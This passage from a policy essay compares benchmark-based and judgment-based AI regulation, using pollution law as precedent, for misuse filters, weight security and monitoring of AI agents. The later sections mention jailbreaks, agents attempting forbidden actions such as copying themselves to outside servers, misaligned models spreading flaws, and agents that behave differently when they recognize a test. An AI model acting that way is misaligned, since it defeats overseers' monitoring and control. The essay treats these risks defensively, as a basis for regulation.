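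Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting with broad principles. A law might require developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level" and let them choose the methods. Regulators would need access to developers' information and the power to correct bad practices, and they would urgently need to build up their own expertise. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. As good practice became clearer, specific rules would replace many of the principles.

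Their reasoning rests on seven stated assumptions. The most important for benchmarks are that safety practices are still immature, that regulators know less than companies, and that judging whether a company's practices are adequate is easier than writing detailed rules. They say a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

Direct judgment has clear advantages over a benchmark. It allows a finding that even the best developer is inadequate, and it can account for how a company's safeguards work together. It also requires assessing the remaining risk before a model's release, whereas the Clean Air Act allows eight years for that assessment.

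But the history of toxic air pollution is a strong argument against relying on an "acceptable level" standard alone. That phrase is much like the "ample margin of safety" that Congress prescribed in 1970, under which EPA had issued only seven standards after 20 years. *AI Regulation*, an essay for a George Washington Law Review symposium, raises the similar question of which standards and metrics regulators could use when experts have no technical consensus and no clear path to one. A regulator who must judge adequacy without an agreed measure is likely to lose arguments with a company that knows far more about its own models.

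A benchmark helps most in arguments about whether a safeguard is possible. *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, a legislator's article in Transformer, concedes that AI companies know their own best practices better than regulators do, but says that without enforcement they race to the bottom. If a rival already uses a safeguard, the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is possible, and the company has to explain why it hasn't done the same. Benchmarks and direct judgment therefore work better together, with the benchmark as a minimum and direct judgment used to decide whether that minimum is enough.

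The principles approach also needs a number eventually. For misuse, Schuett and colleagues suggest that standard-setting bodies could require models to reach "a certain level of robustness to jailbreaking." Somebody has to choose that level, and the best developers' results are the obvious reference point.

Lawmakers have shown some interest in direct judgment. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed required "reasonable" safeguards and told companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. But the final law relies on each developer's own framework. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes a draft federal bill under which independent companies would regularly evaluate whether developers are doing enough to reduce risk, much as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would.

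Schuett and colleagues suggest stationing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. Inspectors who work closely with a company may come to see things its way. Lindsey describes how US nuclear inspectors keep offices at the plants but report to independent regional administrators.

Others oppose special rules for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants Congress to block state rules on how companies design and train AI models. States could still enforce general laws such as consumer protection, and federal agencies would police demonstrated harms.

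The case for waiting is good where a mistake is small enough to learn from. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because the mistake would be the disaster the law was meant to prevent. The warning about chasing technology is still useful, but it applies more to rules that name particular methods than to limits on results that a regulator can update.

### Misuse filters: the best demonstrated result

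Misuse filters suit a limit based on the best performer. People seeking to misuse AI can choose the model with the weakest filters, outsiders can test filters without a company's help, and the gap between the best and worst developers is large. The limit should apply to results, so that developers can use different designs.

A regulator could introduce the limit in two steps, as the Clean Water Act did with BPT and BAT, but over months instead of years. Within three months, every developer whose models could help with a catastrophe would have to withstand the attacks that the industry already knows how to stop. FAR.AI's minimum standard could serve as the list of those attacks. Within a year, each developer would have to match the best result in the regulator's own tests, which the regulator would repeat every year. The limit would cover models already on the market, because a developer can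 add or replace a filter without retraining the model. The law would not let the limit fall if the best-performing developer relaxed its safeguards.

Experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system the UK AI Security Institute has tested, so matching the best performer's safeguards would not prove that a model is safe. Developers of the most capable models should also have to submit a safety case.

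Several findings would change this answer. If the leader's result depended on staff or data that rivals could not obtain, an average of the best three would be fairer but somewhat less safe. If expert hours were a poor predictor of what real attackers can do, the regulator should drop the number and judge filters directly. If the strict limit made models refuse many legitimate requests in medicine or biology, the cost comparison in BPT would become more attractive.

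Equally capable models with weak filters could also become freely available outside the law's reach. Even a very strict limit would then stop few determined attackers. If dangerous capabilities spread this widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that restrictions on possessing such models would work without intensive international coordination, and they think massive spending to make critical infrastructure more resilient would be amply justified.

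### Model weights: what the thief can do

A best-performer rule is a poor fit for model weight security. A regulator can't wait for many thefts to show whose security is best, and even the best security may be too weak.

The regulator does, however, know something about the thieves. According to Schuett and colleagues, national security experts have extensive knowledge, some of it classified, of how sophisticated attackers work, which many people in industry lack. Schuett and colleagues favor moderately specific security requirements. The details depend heavily on how each company sets up its systems, but experts have already written fairly prescriptive guidelines for AI.

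The level should therefore depend on the attackers that a model is likely to draw. A model that a foreign intelligence service would want needs protection against one, even if no developer provides it yet. This is a harm-based standard, but it avoids much of the difficulty that EPA had with cancer risk. The regulator only has to find out whether a skilled team playing the attacker can steal the weights, not estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

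Pollution law offers precedent for requiring more than current practice, and even BPT sometimes allows it. Under Section 111's "adequately demonstrated" test, security methods that work in defense or intelligence agencies could count as demonstrated even if no AI company uses them. Until a regulator sets the full requirement, a minimum standard based on practices that at least two developers already follow would improve safeguards at developers that lag behind. The Clean Air Act allows similar rules about equipment and practices where measuring emissions isn't feasible.

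The duty should apply to the whole company, because a rule that covered only model weights would not cover the two failures Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. In one, a developer guards its models well but lets a foreign adversary steal a powerful algorithm. In the other, a developer fails to vet employees who then sabotage its safety systems.

If confidential inspections showed that one developer could already resist the kind of attack an intelligence service could mount, a BAT limit based on that developer would be simpler and easier to defend in court. Very expensive security would be harder to justify if stolen weights lost most of their value within a few months because better models replaced them. Strict security would also be harder to justify if evidence showed that it seriously slowed safety research, since the company's own researchers need access to the models.

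### AI agents: judgment first, then a floor

The assumptions behind the principles approach look strongest for loss of control. Developers began monitoring agents only recently, regulators have little experience with it, and most public tests don't measure it. ARI reported in 2026 that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. Even developers may not know what would be adequate for agents.

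A single monitored model is also too narrow a target for a standard. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety depends largely on the systems and processes around a model and needs continuous monitoring. A model that doesn't share its developer's aims might help train new models or monitor the company's security, and its flaw could then spread to systems that looked safe when tested separately.

A regulator should therefore begin with a principle, such as a duty on developers to detect and stop harmful actions by their own AI agents before those actions cause serious damage. This duty would also cover agents that developers use internally. Each developer would explain in a safety case how it meets the duty, and the regulator would judge whether the explanation is sound.

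The regulator could meanwhile develop a common test. An agent inside each company might attempt 100 forbidden actions, such as copying itself to an outside server, in an environment where it could do no real damage. The test would measure how many attempts the company's monitoring caught, and how quickly. If five developers caught 95, 90, 80, 60 and 30 attempts, the regulator could base a floor on those results.

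An average standard makes more sense for agents' forbidden actions than for misuse, because each developer's failures add to the total. If the five companies' agents each attempted the same number of forbidden actions, 145 of every 500 would now get through. Requiring every company to block at least the average share, 71%, would bring the two worst companies up to that level and cut the number to 93. Requiring the best result would cut it to 25, but it might push every company toward the leader's monitoring system, and one trick could then defeat all five. The regulator could start at the average and move toward the best result if it learned that different systems could achieve it.

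The choice would change if a single uncaught action could be catastrophic. Preventing the first failure would then matter much more than reducing the average number of failures, and it would be easier to justify a limit set at the best performer's level, or an order to stop using certain agents. The choice would also change if agents learned to recognize staged tests. A high score might then show only that the agent had behaved differently because it was being tested, so the regulator would have to keep judging each company's safeguards directly.
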